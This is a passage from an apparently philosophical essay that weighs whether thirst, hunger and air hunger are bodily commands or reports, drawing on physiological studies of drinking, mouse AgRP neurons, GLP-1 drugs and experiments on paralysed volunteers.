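| Six adults after exercise | Drank freely | Yes | Yes | Lower within 5 minutes |
| Six adults after exercise | Drank while a tube removed the water | Yes | No | Lower within 5 minutes |
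| Six adults after exercise | Received water by tube | No | Yes | No fall within 5 minutes |

The results for the six adults fit imperativism, but they also fit the view that thirst relief depends on a forecast based on signals from the mouth and throat. Drinking relieved thirst quickly even when the body kept little of the water, and water delivered by stomach tube brought no quick relief. Swallowing normally means that water is on its way, so the forecast would be wrong if the water was then removed, and it would miss water that came through a tube.

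The hormone vasopressin gives a reason to prefer the forecast explanation. In the same study, its level in the blood, like thirst, fell within five minutes when people drank, whether or not the water stayed down, but not when the water came through a tube. Vasopressin is released automatically, and no one supposes that its release commands the person to do anything, so obedience can't explain the fall. If signals from the mouth and throat lower vasopressin before the water affects the blood, they can presumably reduce thirst in the same way.

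Over longer periods, relief depends more on water reaching the body than on the act of drinking. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, a history of the field, recounts experiments on animals that kept drinking when everything they swallowed ran out through an opening in the gullet. Animals stopped drinking when water was placed directly in their stomachs. Doctors also found that a drip of salt and bicarbonate solution into a vein relieved the intense thirst of cholera patients without their drinking anything. If thirst is a command, then drinking is neither enough to satisfy it nor always necessary.

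An imperativist could reply that the command is to take a certain amount of water into the body by drinking, and that it lapses if the body no longer needs the water. This would explain all these results, as well as why thirst fades gradually, which would be odd if the command were just "Drink!", since one swallow would satisfy that. On Klein's account, the command's priority could drop as the need shrinks. But then thirst fades because the brain lowers its estimate of how much water the body needs, and obeying the command matters only because drinking normally lowers that estimate.

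Forecasting doesn't show that thirst is a report. The brain could use an estimate of future water balance to time a command just as well as a warning. A parent who sees dark clouds may say "It's going to rain" or "Take your coat", and both remarks rest on the same forecast. Kononova's argument succeeds as a defence because it shows that early relief is compatible with thirst being a report, but it gives no independent reason to think that thirst is one.

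### Where thirst is felt

Thirst is harder to locate than an itch, which comes with a command to scratch a particular place. Most people would say they feel thirst in the mouth and throat, but drinking isn't done to the mouth in the way that scratching is done to an elbow. If the theory gave thirst a location, the command would have to be something like "Put water in your mouth and get it down your throat!"

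Klein avoids this by denying that thirst has a bodily location. According to Kononova, Klein holds that people mistakenly locate thirst in the mouth because a dry mouth often accompanies it, and hunger in the stomach because of stomach cramps. Kononova objects that this leaves an obvious feature of the experience out of what the theory has to explain. It also leaves the puzzle of why anyone would mistake a command with no location for a sensation in the throat.

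Physiologists had a similar dispute long before philosophers did. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* describes one school that thought thirst was a local sensation arising in the mouth and throat, and another that thought it was a general sensation caused by the loss of water throughout the body. Cutting the nerves of the throat did not affect thirst. Some researchers later distinguished "true" thirst, which comes from a lack of water in the tissues, from "false" thirst, which comes from a dry mouth. Moistening the mouth relieves false thirst only for a while.

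Several animals drink without a dry mouth. Kononova cites a study by Inenaga and Ono in which rats received a drug that dehydrated them without reducing their saliva, and they drank as thirsty rats do. The drug might have prompted the drinking directly, however. *Water Drinking Behavior Associated with Aversive Arousal in Rats* recounts that certain drugs act on the brain to make rats drink even when they have just drunk their fill. Sheep, goats, cattle and camels are more natural examples, because they need saliva to digest their food and keep producing it when short of water. Denton and colleagues point out that these animals become very thirsty with wet mouths, and conclude that a dry mouth amplifies thirst but is not its main source.

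This evidence supports Klein, because if thirst can occur without a dry mouth, the two are not the same thing. It doesn't show that thirst has no felt location. A camel might feel thirst in its throat or all over its body, but it can't report where.

On the other side, Kononova's *The role of mouth state in the termination of drinking behavior* describes an experiment in which 22 people drank water through a straw until they felt they had drunk enough. In the dry-mouth condition, they exercised for 20 minutes and then drank with two rolls of cotton wool in each cheek. Kononova reports that the cotton wool made people drink more water and for longer. The feeling in the mouth therefore affects how much people drink.

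A dry mouth also affects what people like to drink. In *Mouth state*, Brunstrom and MacRae dried people's mouths artificially and found that this made water at 3 °C more pleasant, with a smaller effect for water at 13, 23 or 33 °C. An effect this large would be surprising if thirst were only a command to take in water.

Klein could accept both results by treating a dry mouth as a homeostatic sensation separate from thirst. It has a location, it is unpleasant, and it calls for wetting the mouth, which is slightly different from what thirst calls for. The results from the men given the salt drip fit this proposal fairly well. Rinsing relieved the dryness but left two-thirds of the thirst, and drinking removed the rest. But dryness seems to have made up as much as a third of the thirst the men reported, which is a large share if people merely confuse it with thirst. Some of the drop in thirst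 after rinsing may instead have come from the brain treating a wet mouth as a sign that water was on its way.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask thirsty people with wet mouths where they still feel thirst. Klein's denial would look hard to defend if they pointed to the throat, but quite reasonable if they could not say.

In one way, the denial is easier to believe about hunger because, as Armstrong saw, hunger has no single sensation of its own. A command to put food in the stomach might explain the hollow feeling there, but not the lightheadedness. Klein can say that hunger is the same command each time and only the accompanying sensations differ. Kononova regards hunger as a set of bodily sensations, none of which is present every time. On this view hunger is still bodily, but it remains unclear what makes all of these sensations hunger.

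Indicativists also have trouble explaining where thirst is felt. Kononova suggests on their behalf that a homeostatic sensation is felt where it represents something as happening, so nausea is felt in the stomach because it represents trouble there. But a shortage of water affects the whole body, and the brain detects it in the blood, so by that rule thirst should feel as widespread as fatigue. An indicativist can say that the feeling in the mouth correctly represents a dry mouth, but this separates the dryness from the representation of the body's need for water, much as Klein separates it from the command to drink.

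## Hunger: an order, a discomfort or a sharper appetite

In mice, thirst neurons become less active as the animal drinks. The best-known hunger neurons become less active earlier, when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. This is a problem for the view that hunger is the command "Eat!", because the command would seem to lapse before the mouse obeyed it. It is just as much a problem for the view that hunger is a discomfort that eating removes, because the discomfort would be over before the meal began. Some neuroscientists think hunger instead works mainly by making food more attractive.

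### Neurons that go quiet before the first bite

AgRP neurons, named after the agouti-related peptide they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus at the base of the hypothalamus. Hormones link their activity to the body's energy stores. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, a hungry animal has more ghrelin in its blood, which excites these neurons, and less leptin and insulin, which inhibit them. When researchers activate the neurons in a fed mouse, it eats voraciously. Cassidy and Tong (2017) report in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* that adult mice that lose these neurons stop eating and starve. Mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally, perhaps because the young brain develops other ways to control feeding.

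Researchers used to assume that AgRP neurons stay active during a meal and quieten as hormone levels return to normal. In 2015, recordings from awake mice showed that the neurons' activity falls within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, which is much too fast for a hormone to be the cause.

This early fall resembles the early relief from thirst, which Kononova explains as a forecast. Knowable Magazine's *Neurons that make us feel hangry* describes an experiment in which mice ate a calorie-free gel. At first the gel briefly quietened their AgRP neurons, but each bite had less effect as the mice learned that the gel did not nourish them. Calories in the gut quietened the neurons more reliably.

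### Would a mouse turn its hunger off?

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports that mice came to avoid places and flavours they had experienced while their AgRP neurons were artificially activated, and to prefer those they had experienced while the neurons were silenced. The researchers concluded that AgRP activity is unpleasant, and that its fall when a hungry animal finds food helps the animal learn which places and flavours lead to a meal.

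If hunger is unpleasant, mice should work to stop it, as thirsty mice do. But Betley's mice did not learn to turn off their AgRP neurons. Chen, Lin and colleagues repeated the test in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). Their six mice could press a lever to pause the stimulating light for 20 seconds, but they didn't learn to do so either.

Chen and colleagues then tried to imitate the natural order, in which the neurons are active before the meal and quiet during it. They used light to activate the AgRP neurons of fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then switched off the light and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of light raised what they ate over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of light. Making the mice wait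 half an hour between the light and the food reduced the effect only modestly. Mice also worked for food after the light had gone off. On average, they pressed a lever for pellets 223 times and a lever that did nothing 28 times.

When the same procedure was used on the thirst neurons of mice, activating them with light for an hour before the mice could reach water did not change how much they drank afterwards.

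| | Thirst neurons | AgRP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Light on while the mouse can drink or eat | Drinks heavily | Eats heavily |
| Light on beforehand, then off | No extra drinking | Eats heavily |
| Mouse avoids what it experienced during the light | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse presses a lever to pause the light | Yes | No |

Chen and colleagues concluded that AgRP neurons drive eating mostly through a lasting positive signal, which makes food more rewarding. Two further experiments supported this. In one, mice were given sugar-free strawberry and orange gels. For four days, the researchers activated the mice's AgRP neurons for half an hour before giving them the gel they liked less, and by the end the mice preferred it. In the other, mice learned to press a lever that switched on their own AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time. They learned this only if food was available during training, so the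 activity was not rewarding in itself, although once trained, they kept pressing when the food was gone. This is a little like people going for a walk before a big dinner to work up an appetite.

Relief could also explain the gel experiment. The mice ate the gel just after the light went off, so they tasted it as AgRP activity fell, and Betley and colleagues would expect them to like a flavour that came with relief. The self-stimulation experiment is harder to explain this way, because the mice were turning on the activity that is supposed to be unpleasant.

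### Hunger that outlasts the firing

The lasting signal seems to depend on neuropeptide Y, another substance that AgRP neurons release. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) switched the light on and off every two minutes while mice had constant access to food. Ordinary mice ate as much with the light off as with it on. Mice that could not make neuropeptide Y stopped eating within seconds of the light going off. They behaved normally again once the researchers restored it in their AgRP neurons alone. In ordinary mice, the signal took about 4 minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay.

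These figures weaken the main evidence against the discomfort view. If hunger takes most of an hour to fade, a mouse that presses a lever to pause its hunger neurons for 20 seconds gets almost no relief, so it has little reason to learn to press. Thirst fades much faster when its neurons stop firing, and mice did learn to press the lever to pause those. A fairer test would let mice earn a pause of an hour or more, though they might then struggle to connect the relief with the lever.

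The slow decay also removes the puzzle about commands. AgRP activity apparently starts a longer process that keeps the animal eating. The command could stay in force as long as that process lasts, so the early fall in AgRP activity does not refute imperativism.

Chen and colleagues suggested a compromise in 2016, that AgRP activity may be unpleasant before an animal finds food and leave behind a signal that makes food more rewarding once it has. Later work on learning partly supports both views. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* supports the idea that animals learn from the fall in activity. Its mice later overate in a place where their AgRP activity had dropped at the right moment, but not in a place where it had stayed high throughout. However, *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* found that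 such overeating depends mainly on having eaten in the place while hungry, and that having been hungry there was not enough to explain it.

### Hunger as something a mouse can recognise

These experiments measure what mice eat, press or avoid, and none of them shows directly whether the mice feel hungry. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) sought more direct evidence in *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger* by training mice to indicate how long they had gone without food. After 22 hours without food, only one lever produced sugar pellets, and after one hour, only the other did. The mice needed 60 sessions on average to learn this. In the tests, both levers produced pellets, so a mouse's choice showed which condition it took itself to be in.

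When the researchers activated AgRP neurons in fed mice, the mice made more than 80% of their presses on the lever for fasting. They did not press faster than before, which suggests that they were not simply keener on the pellets. The mice could apparently recognise hunger by something other than how much the food attracted them, which counts against the view that hunger is only a sharper appetite. The cue might have been a discomfort, an urge or a bodily sensation, but the experiment does not show which.

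Silencing AgRP neurons in fasted mice did not change the animals' choice. Fokas and Logothetis (2025), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis*, say that activity in these neurons is necessary and sufficient for hunger, but Siemian's results support only the claim that it is sufficient. Perhaps a mouse that has not eaten for 22 hours can rely on other signs, such as an empty stomach.

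Siemian and colleagues also activated a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that makes mice consume almost anything, including sugar, alcohol and wood, according to Cassidy and Tong. Fed mice did not choose the fasting lever when these neurons were active. So, judging by its choices, an animal can be driven to eat by a brain state that doesn't make it hungry. A pure imperativist can say that these neurons trigger chewing directly, or that they issue some other command, but then needs a way to distinguish a command to eat from a mere push to eat. The greater selectivity of AgRP neurons may help. When the researchers had reduced the value of a food by sating the mice or making them sick, AgRP activity still drove them specifically towards calories.

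### Wanting, liking and obeying

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting* food from *liking* it. The more an animal wants food, the harder it will work for it and the more strongly signs of food attract it. Liking is the pleasure of eating, which researchers often judge from an animal's face. Rats, for example, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes.

AgRP neurons increase wanting. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, activating them in five fed mice raised the share of food trials from 22% to 65%. It also strengthened the response to signs of food in dopamine neurons, which help to motivate the pursuit of rewards. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* found that AgRP activity increased dopamine release when mice got food, but not when they got a plastic tube. The response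 to unfamiliar chocolate pellets was modest at first and grew once the mice knew them. Dopamine rose while the AgRP neurons were active and the mice had food, which is evidence against Cassidy and Tong's earlier proposal that these neurons restrain the reward system until food appears.

The evidence on liking is thinner. According to *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, AgRP activity makes mice prefer sweet tastes more strongly and tolerate bitter and sour ones better. The food may taste better to them, or they may put up with the taste because they want the food.

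An imperativist could accept all of this. Klein has to explain why people obey the body's commands, and perhaps they obey hunger because it makes food attractive. But if the attraction is enough to get an animal to eat, it is hard to see what the command adds. Cassidy and Tong report that active AgRP neurons make thirsty mice less interested in water, and mice generally less interested in company. We would expect this if hunger were a high-priority command, but also if it made food more attractive than anything else available.

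To separate the three views, one would have to change one thing at a time:

- If hunger is a discomfort, a drug that removed only the unpleasantness should remove the push to eat, even if food still tasted as good as ever.
- If hunger is a sharper appetite, it should amount to very little when there is no food around and the person is not thinking about any.
- If hunger is an order, some push to eat should remain when nothing on offer is appealing and the person does not feel bad.

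The second prediction looks doubtful, since people can be hungry with nothing in the fridge and no particular food in mind. Testing the third requires people who can describe what they feel, because a mouse that eats bland food without avoiding the place might still find the food attractive. So far, I think the mouse experiments support discomfort and attraction better than a separate order, but mostly because those two are easier to test.

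### Salt and protein

Klein treats hunger as more than one command. He distinguishes a hunger for salt from a hunger for protein by what each commands us to eat. This seems sensible, and it also separates a hunger for salt from thirst, although losing fluid can cause both.

Sodium appetite is strong and does not need to be learned. In 1940 Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described a small boy whose adrenal glands were failing, so his body could not retain sodium. He ate salt by the spoonful, and died after a hospital put him on an ordinary diet. Rats without adrenal glands also seek out salt, but Marvin Nachman found in the 1960s that they will at first drink lithium chloride too, which tastes similar and makes them ill. If their hunger is a command, its content seems closer to "Eat what tastes salty!" than to "Eat sodium!" An imperativist might answer that the command is for sodium and the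 rats carry it out wrongly. The rats' behaviour is consistent with both descriptions.

A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge bears more directly on the choice between order, discomfort and attraction. Rats learned that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of solution as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, although the solution had tasted disgusting every time they had been given it.

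The result makes most sense if the lack of sodium made salt attractive to the rats, and the attraction spread to the lever that had been paired with it. They could not have learned to chew the lever from relief, because salt had never relieved them of anything. The command "Eat salt!" does not explain the chewing well either, since the metal lever contained no salt. The rats may also have felt a discomfort or an urge, but neither alone would make them chew on a lever.

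A hunger for protein is harder for Klein to explain because no single taste identifies protein. Animals have to learn, at least in part, which foods contain it. A rat presumably doesn't know what protein is, so the command would have to pick out the right foods in some other way, perhaps as "Eat more of what helped last time!" Explaining the hunger as attraction avoids this problem, because foods can become more appealing without the animal being able to represent what they have in common. Indicativists face a similar problem if they say the rat's hunger represents a shortage of protein.

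### Turning hunger down

Drugs such as liraglutide and semaglutide, which imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals, reduce hunger in millions of people who can describe the change. Tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone. Many patients say their "food noise" has quietened, which *Food Noise in Obesity* describes as persistent or intrusive thoughts about food. The review says that food noise overlaps with craving and with responsiveness to food cues, and that no hormone or brain measure corresponds specifically to scores on food noise questionnaires.

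Food noise consists of thoughts about food. It need not come with any feeling in the body, and it can bother someone who has eaten enough, so it is not much like an itch. If it is a command, the body has no reason to give it. It looks more like an attraction to food that holds a person's attention.

*Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attraction of rich food can be separated from hunger. Mice that had lost most of one type of neuron in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, ate less high-fat food than other mice when they were already full, but as much as the others after fasting. They also gained almost no weight over five weeks of eating only high-fat food.

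People taking the drugs are also less hungry before breakfast, which suggests that the drugs reduce more than this kind of attraction. *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* reports that the drug lowered overall appetite even in people who had been fasting. By the sixth week, they ate 72% less than before treatment at a lunch where they could have as much as they liked. In Siemian's lever test, liraglutide changed how mice responded to being fed or fasted, while three other drugs known to reduce eating or weight, including phentermine, did not. This is some evidence that liraglutide alters the internal state that mice recognise as hunger, and that eating can fall without such a change.

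It is less clear how much the drugs reduce the appeal of particular foods. Tirzepatide weakened the brain's response to fatty, sugary foods, but people cut back on protein, fat and carbohydrate about equally. *Revisiting food addiction in the era of GLP-1–based obesity pharmacotherapy* argues that this class of drugs shifts preferences away from rich food, and cites a 39% fall in the calories that people on semaglutide got from high-fat, high-sugar items. But *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists at the Crossroads of Circadian Biology* cites a trial of oral semaglutide in which people ate nearly 40% less of everything. The figures come from different trials, but they suggest that a fall of this size in rich food may just reflect eating less. Better evidence for a real shift comes from a 12-week trial in which semaglutide markedly reduced people's preference for fatty foods.

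The effects of these drugs may fade within months. *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data* describes a study of 20 people with diabetes in which liraglutide weakened the brain's response to pictures of food after 10 days, but after 12 weeks its effect no longer differed from insulin's. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss* reports that with dulaglutide, a weaker drug of the same kind, appetite itself returned to its earlier level after three months.

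Most trials find that hunger ratings, cravings and food intake fall together, so they can't show which change causes the others. A single hunger rating also combines a hollow stomach, an urge to eat and the appeal of food. Researchers could ask about each separately every day during the first weeks of treatment, before people have lost much weight. If someone still had a hollow stomach but felt no urge to eat, that would be a problem for the view that the bodily feeling *is* the command. A person who felt they had to eat, even though they were not uncomfortable and food no longer appealed to them, would provide the best evidence yet that hunger is a command.

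## Breathlessness: the command to breathe

Hunger and thirst call for acts that the body can't perform automatically, but the brainstem keeps the breathing muscles working whether or not the person is thinking about it. Kononova counts breathing, coughing and vomiting among the acts that would continue even if someone lost the parts of the brain that make decisions, and doubts that such acts need a command.

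But automatic breathing is sometimes not enough. A swimmer under water has to come up, and a runner may have to slow down. Both require deliberate action, so a command could still be useful. It would have to be closer to "Get some air!", which lets the swimmer surface first, because a swimmer who obeyed "Breathe in!" at once would drown. This fits Klein's view that the body's commands leave people some choice about when and how to obey.

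### Three kinds of breathlessness

The clinical term for breathlessness is dyspnea, and it covers several feelings. *Dyspnea*, a chapter in a medical textbook, distinguishes three. One is the sense of effort, which people notice when they jog and which isn't particularly uncomfortable. It probably comes from the extra drive the brain sends to the breathing muscles, together with the signals those muscles send back.

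Chest tightness is mainly a symptom of asthma. It may come from inflamed airways, but nobody has proved this. Researchers once attributed it to the extra work of breathing through narrowed airways, but in a 2002 study, people with narrowed airways still felt tightness while a ventilator let their breathing muscles rest.

Air hunger is the urge to breathe that builds during a long breath-hold. Patients describe it as suffocating or not getting enough air. Denton also uses it as evidence about how consciousness began. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* describes the three feelings of breathlessness as only partly separable, and a patient can have more than one at once.

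Klein's command to breathe fits only air hunger. The sense of effort, if it calls for anything, calls for easing off. Chest tightness calls for wider airways, but nobody can widen their airways at will, and people with asthma have to learn that an inhaler helps. An imperativist might class tightness as a kind of pain. Either way, "breathlessness" doesn't name just one homeostatic sensation, so its content can't be a single command.

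### How air hunger arises

*Dyspnea* explains air hunger as a balance between two influences, one of which is the brainstem's drive to breathe. Chemoreceptors, which sense the chemistry of the blood, increase this drive when carbon dioxide rises, oxygen falls or the blood becomes more acidic. People don't usually notice the drive, but once it is strong enough, a signal seems to pass up to the forebrain and they feel air hunger.

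The other influence is feedback from stretch receptors in the airways. These receptors fire as the lungs inflate, which reduces air hunger. A jogger, who is breathing deeply, can therefore have a strong drive to breathe without much air hunger. *Air hunger* (2021) explains that researchers produce the feeling in a laboratory by raising the drive to breathe while restricting how much the person can breathe.

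During a breath-hold, oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises, but the rise in carbon dioxide usually causes the urge to breathe. The blood normally carries more oxygen than the body needs at rest, and a moderate fall in oxygen has little effect on the drive to breathe. A small rise in carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic and increases the drive sharply. A fall in oxygen can also cause air hunger, but usually only when the fall is large.

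Feedback from the lungs probably explains why the first breath after a breath-hold is such a relief. That breath does not return carbon dioxide to normal, and according to Physiology News, it brings relief even if it consists of nitrogen and carbon dioxide, with no oxygen.

As with early relief from thirst, there are two possible explanations. The person may have obeyed the command to breathe, or the brain may treat an inflated lung as a sign that fresh air has arrived. In *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996), six healthy adults with raised carbon dioxide controlled a ventilator that pushed air into their lungs, trying to keep their air hunger as low as possible. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because working a ventilator is a way of obeying the command "Get some air!"

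Inhaled furosemide, a drug, offers a better test. It seems to reduce air hunger by making the lungs' stretch receptors fire more at any given lung volume. People can then feel relief without getting any more air, so obeying the command to breathe can't explain the relief. Klein could still say that the drug cancels the command, but the cancellation would then depend on signals from the lungs, not on what the person has done.

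### The argument from carbon dioxide

Klein uses the role of carbon dioxide as evidence that air hunger is a command. As Kononova presents the argument, people can't tell from the feeling itself that carbon dioxide triggers it and have to learn this from a textbook. Klein takes this as a sign that air hunger exists to make people breathe, not to inform them about the state of the body.

Kononova replies that a feeling can indicate a condition without revealing how the body detects it. Under normal conditions, high carbon dioxide is a reliable sign of low oxygen, so air hunger can indicate low oxygen by way of carbon dioxide. Similarly, a fuel gauge responds to the height of a float in the tank, but drivers read it as showing how much petrol is left, and many don't know about the float.

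This seems a good answer to Klein. Ordinary perception hides its workings too, since nobody can discover by looking at a tomato that colour vision relies on three kinds of cell in the retina. But it is less clear that air hunger reports low oxygen, because oxygen and carbon dioxide don't always change together. Volunteers given extra oxygen still feel severe air hunger when researchers raise their carbon dioxide. If air hunger reports low oxygen, it is false in these experiments. The opposite error is more dangerous. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive breathe out a lot of carbon dioxide and can faint from lack of oxygen before they feel a strong urge to breathe.

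An indicativist could say instead that air hunger reports that breathing isn't keeping up with the body's needs, which is close to how *Dyspnea* describes the feeling. This is a better candidate than a report of high carbon dioxide, which would be false when low oxygen caused the feeling. The broader report covers all the changes in the blood that cause air hunger, and it explains why inflating the lungs matters. It also weakens the signalling argument for imperativism, because the causes of air hunger, like those of thirst, have something in common.

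However, "You aren't breathing enough" is very close to "Breathe more!", so anyone who accepts the first as the content of air hunger has little reason to rule out the second. Air hunger therefore looks like a good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation.

Anxiety can also cause air hunger by increasing the drive to breathe, and the air hunger then makes the person more anxious. This can happen even to someone with a healthy heart and lungs. Both theories can treat such air hunger as they treat contagious itch, as a false report or an unnecessary command.

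### Effort and air hunger compared

On Klein's account, a more intense feeling is a command with a higher priority, so two breathing sensations of similar intensity should be about equally urgent. Robert Banzett's group found in an experiment, reported in *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea* (2008), that such sensations can differ a good deal in how unpleasant they are.

In the effort task, twelve healthy volunteers breathed as hard as they could against a resistance, doing 15 times the work of resting breathing, while their carbon dioxide stayed normal. The task ended when they could not reach a higher target, and none signalled severe discomfort. To produce moderate air hunger, the researchers raised the volunteers' carbon dioxide and restricted their breathing, aiming for breathlessness about as strong as in the effort task. They then repeated this with more carbon dioxide and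 tighter restriction, until the air hunger was intolerable. The volunteers rated the intensity and unpleasantness of each experience.

| Task | Carbon dioxide above resting level | Unpleasantness divided by intensity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal effort | None | 0.64 |
| Moderate air hunger | 6.1 mmHg | 0.95 |
| Intolerable air hunger | 7.7 mmHg | 1.09 |

At an intensity of 5, these averages would give an unpleasantness of about 3 for effort and nearly 5 for moderate air hunger. When asked which task they would prefer to repeat, all twelve people chose the maximal effort.

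The command "Breathe!" does not explain this difference. An imperativist can say that air hunger means "Get some air!" and effort means "Ease off!", which would explain why they are different sensations. But it is unclear why one command would be so much more unpleasant to receive than another with the same priority.

Klein avoids the problem by treating unpleasantness separately. In *Pain vs Suffering*, he points out that mild hunger moves people to eat without being unpleasant, although severe hunger is extremely unpleasant. In his book, he explains the painfulness of pain as a further command not to have the pain. Air hunger might come with a stronger command of this kind than effort does. This is consistent with the results, but then the further command explains the unpleasantness, and "Breathe!" does not.

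Alternatively, ratings of intensity may not measure priority. People rating how strong a sensation is may ignore how urgent it feels, and which task they choose to repeat may be a better guide to urgency. If so, air hunger had the higher priority. This would let an imperativist explain the difference with just two commands, but Klein would have to give up his account of intensity.

The motivation to act may also come partly from emotion. According to *Air hunger*, the sensation evokes anxiety, frustration and fear, which motivate people to do something about their breathing. If so, air hunger could be a frightening report rather than a command. Imperativists would need to show that some urge to breathe remains when the fear is gone.

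Brain scans give some support to treating air hunger and effort separately. Müller, Kerl and Dellweg (2025), in *The Neuroanatomical Correlates of Dyspnea*, combined 13 imaging studies. Breathing against a load activated areas that included the thalamus and part of the cortex that processes bodily sensation, whereas restricted breathing activated the cingulate cortex. They conclude that separate pathways handle the intensity and the unpleasantness of breathlessness. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because loaded and restricted breathing differ in the sensations they produce as well as in how unpleasant they are.

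The volunteers in the 2008 experiment could also ease off when they were breathing hard, but when they were air hungry, the apparatus kept them from getting the air they wanted. Perhaps a command is especially unpleasant when the person can't obey it. Experiments on paralysed volunteers are relevant to this idea, although researchers designed them to answer a different question.

### Air hunger in paralysed people

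Many physiologists once believed that air hunger depended on the breathing muscles. In one version of the theory, the brain detects that the muscles are doing less work than it has signalled them to do. Physiology News recounts that the physiologist Campbell paralysed himself with curare and found that he could go without air from a ventilator for much longer than he could normally hold his breath. This suggested that the feeling needed working muscles. The theory would also have suited indicativists, who could have said that air hunger reports muscles straining without result.

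*Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) tested the theory on four healthy volunteers. The researchers paralysed them completely but did not sedate them. A ventilator supplied oxygen-rich gas at a fixed rate and volume, while the researchers secretly changed the amount of carbon dioxide in it. The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds.

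While paralysed, the four subjects felt little or no air hunger at a median carbon dioxide level of 35 mmHg, but all reported severe air hunger at 44 mmHg. Their ratings had been similar at almost the same levels before the paralysis, and they said afterwards that the feeling was like holding their breath.

In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) found much the same in three people. For the first 20 to 30 minutes, an inflated cuff around one arm preserved finger movement, so the subjects could signal how they felt. Severe breathlessness began at an average of 42 mmHg during breath-holding and 46 mmHg when they rebreathed their own air, neither significantly different from before paralysis. Unlike Campbell, the subjects could not hold out longer when paralysed.

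The two experiments involved only seven people in total, but that is enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel air hunger without contracting the breathing muscles. Paralysis might still change how strong the feeling is, because a modest difference could easily go unnoticed with three or four people in each experiment.

The breath-holding results count somewhat against the idea that air hunger is so unpleasant because people can't obey it. The subjects reached their limit at about the same level of carbon dioxide before paralysis, when they could end a breath-hold by breathing, as during it, when they depended on somebody else to give them air.

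Imperativism is consistent with air hunger persisting during paralysis, because a command can persist even when nobody can carry it out. One person can keep shouting "Open the door!" at another who has lost the key. But a report can also persist when nobody can act on it. The paralysis experiments rule out the view that air hunger reports straining muscles, but they don't show whether it is a command or some other report.

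They do make it more plausible that air hunger comes from a copy, called a corollary discharge, of the brainstem's signal to the breathing muscles. *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort* (Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues, 2000) suggests that what people feel may depend on whether the signal to the muscles starts in the brainstem or in the cortex.

The original signal is a command, at least in the physiologist's sense, but it goes to the muscles, and the forebrain receives only a copy. This supports imperativism less than it first seems to. A manager copied on an email telling the warehouse to ship a parcel learns that the order has gone out, but hasn't been told to ship anything. If the parcel doesn't leave, the manager may have to step in. The forebrain's copy could likewise work as a report, a command or both, depending on how the forebrain uses it.

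### When the urge to breathe is missing

A few people do not feel air hunger at all. In *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993) studied five patients aged 8 to 17 with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a condition present from birth in which breathing does not increase normally when carbon dioxide rises. The patients felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or when they held their breath as long as they could, which was much longer than other people their age managed.

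The feeling and the automatic response were missing together, as expected if air hunger comes from a copy of the brainstem's drive. When three of the patients exercised heavily, their breathing increased nearly as much as other people's, and they felt something like shortness of breath. This fits the same explanation, but Shea and colleagues point out that signals from the chemoreceptors might instead reach the forebrain directly, and that breathlessness during exercise might come from the limbs or from brain centres that control movement.

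Other people lose the urge to breathe only temporarily. Harmata, Rhone and colleagues (2023), in *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures*, studied 20 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. In three of them, breathing kept stopping after a seizure in the amygdala had ended, in one case for more than 13 minutes. The researchers also stimulated the amygdala in 18 patients with currents too weak to cause a seizure. Breathing stopped during stimulation in 16 of them, and in three it kept stopping after the current was off.

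Five patients in total had these lasting effects, one of them after both a seizure and stimulation. None noticed that their breathing had changed or reported air hunger. After stimulation, the patients kept a neutral expression and did not struggle to breathe.

One patient stopped breathing for about a minute on average after the stimulation ended. The patient could breathe when the researchers said to, but stopped again without further instructions. A spoken command had the effect that the body's own command is supposed to have. This fits imperativism, but the patients had also lost awareness that they weren't breathing. Someone who had lost only a report of the body's condition might behave the same way.

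These cases show that a person can lack any urge to breathe while still being able to breathe at will. They can't show how often this happens, or whether the same stimulation would affect a healthy brain the same way. It is also uncertain how much air hunger the patients should have felt. The most precise measurements of carbon dioxide came from one patient who was under anaesthetic at the time, and so could not have reported air hunger. His breathing stayed shallow for more than 15 minutes after one stimulation, although his carbon dioxide was high.

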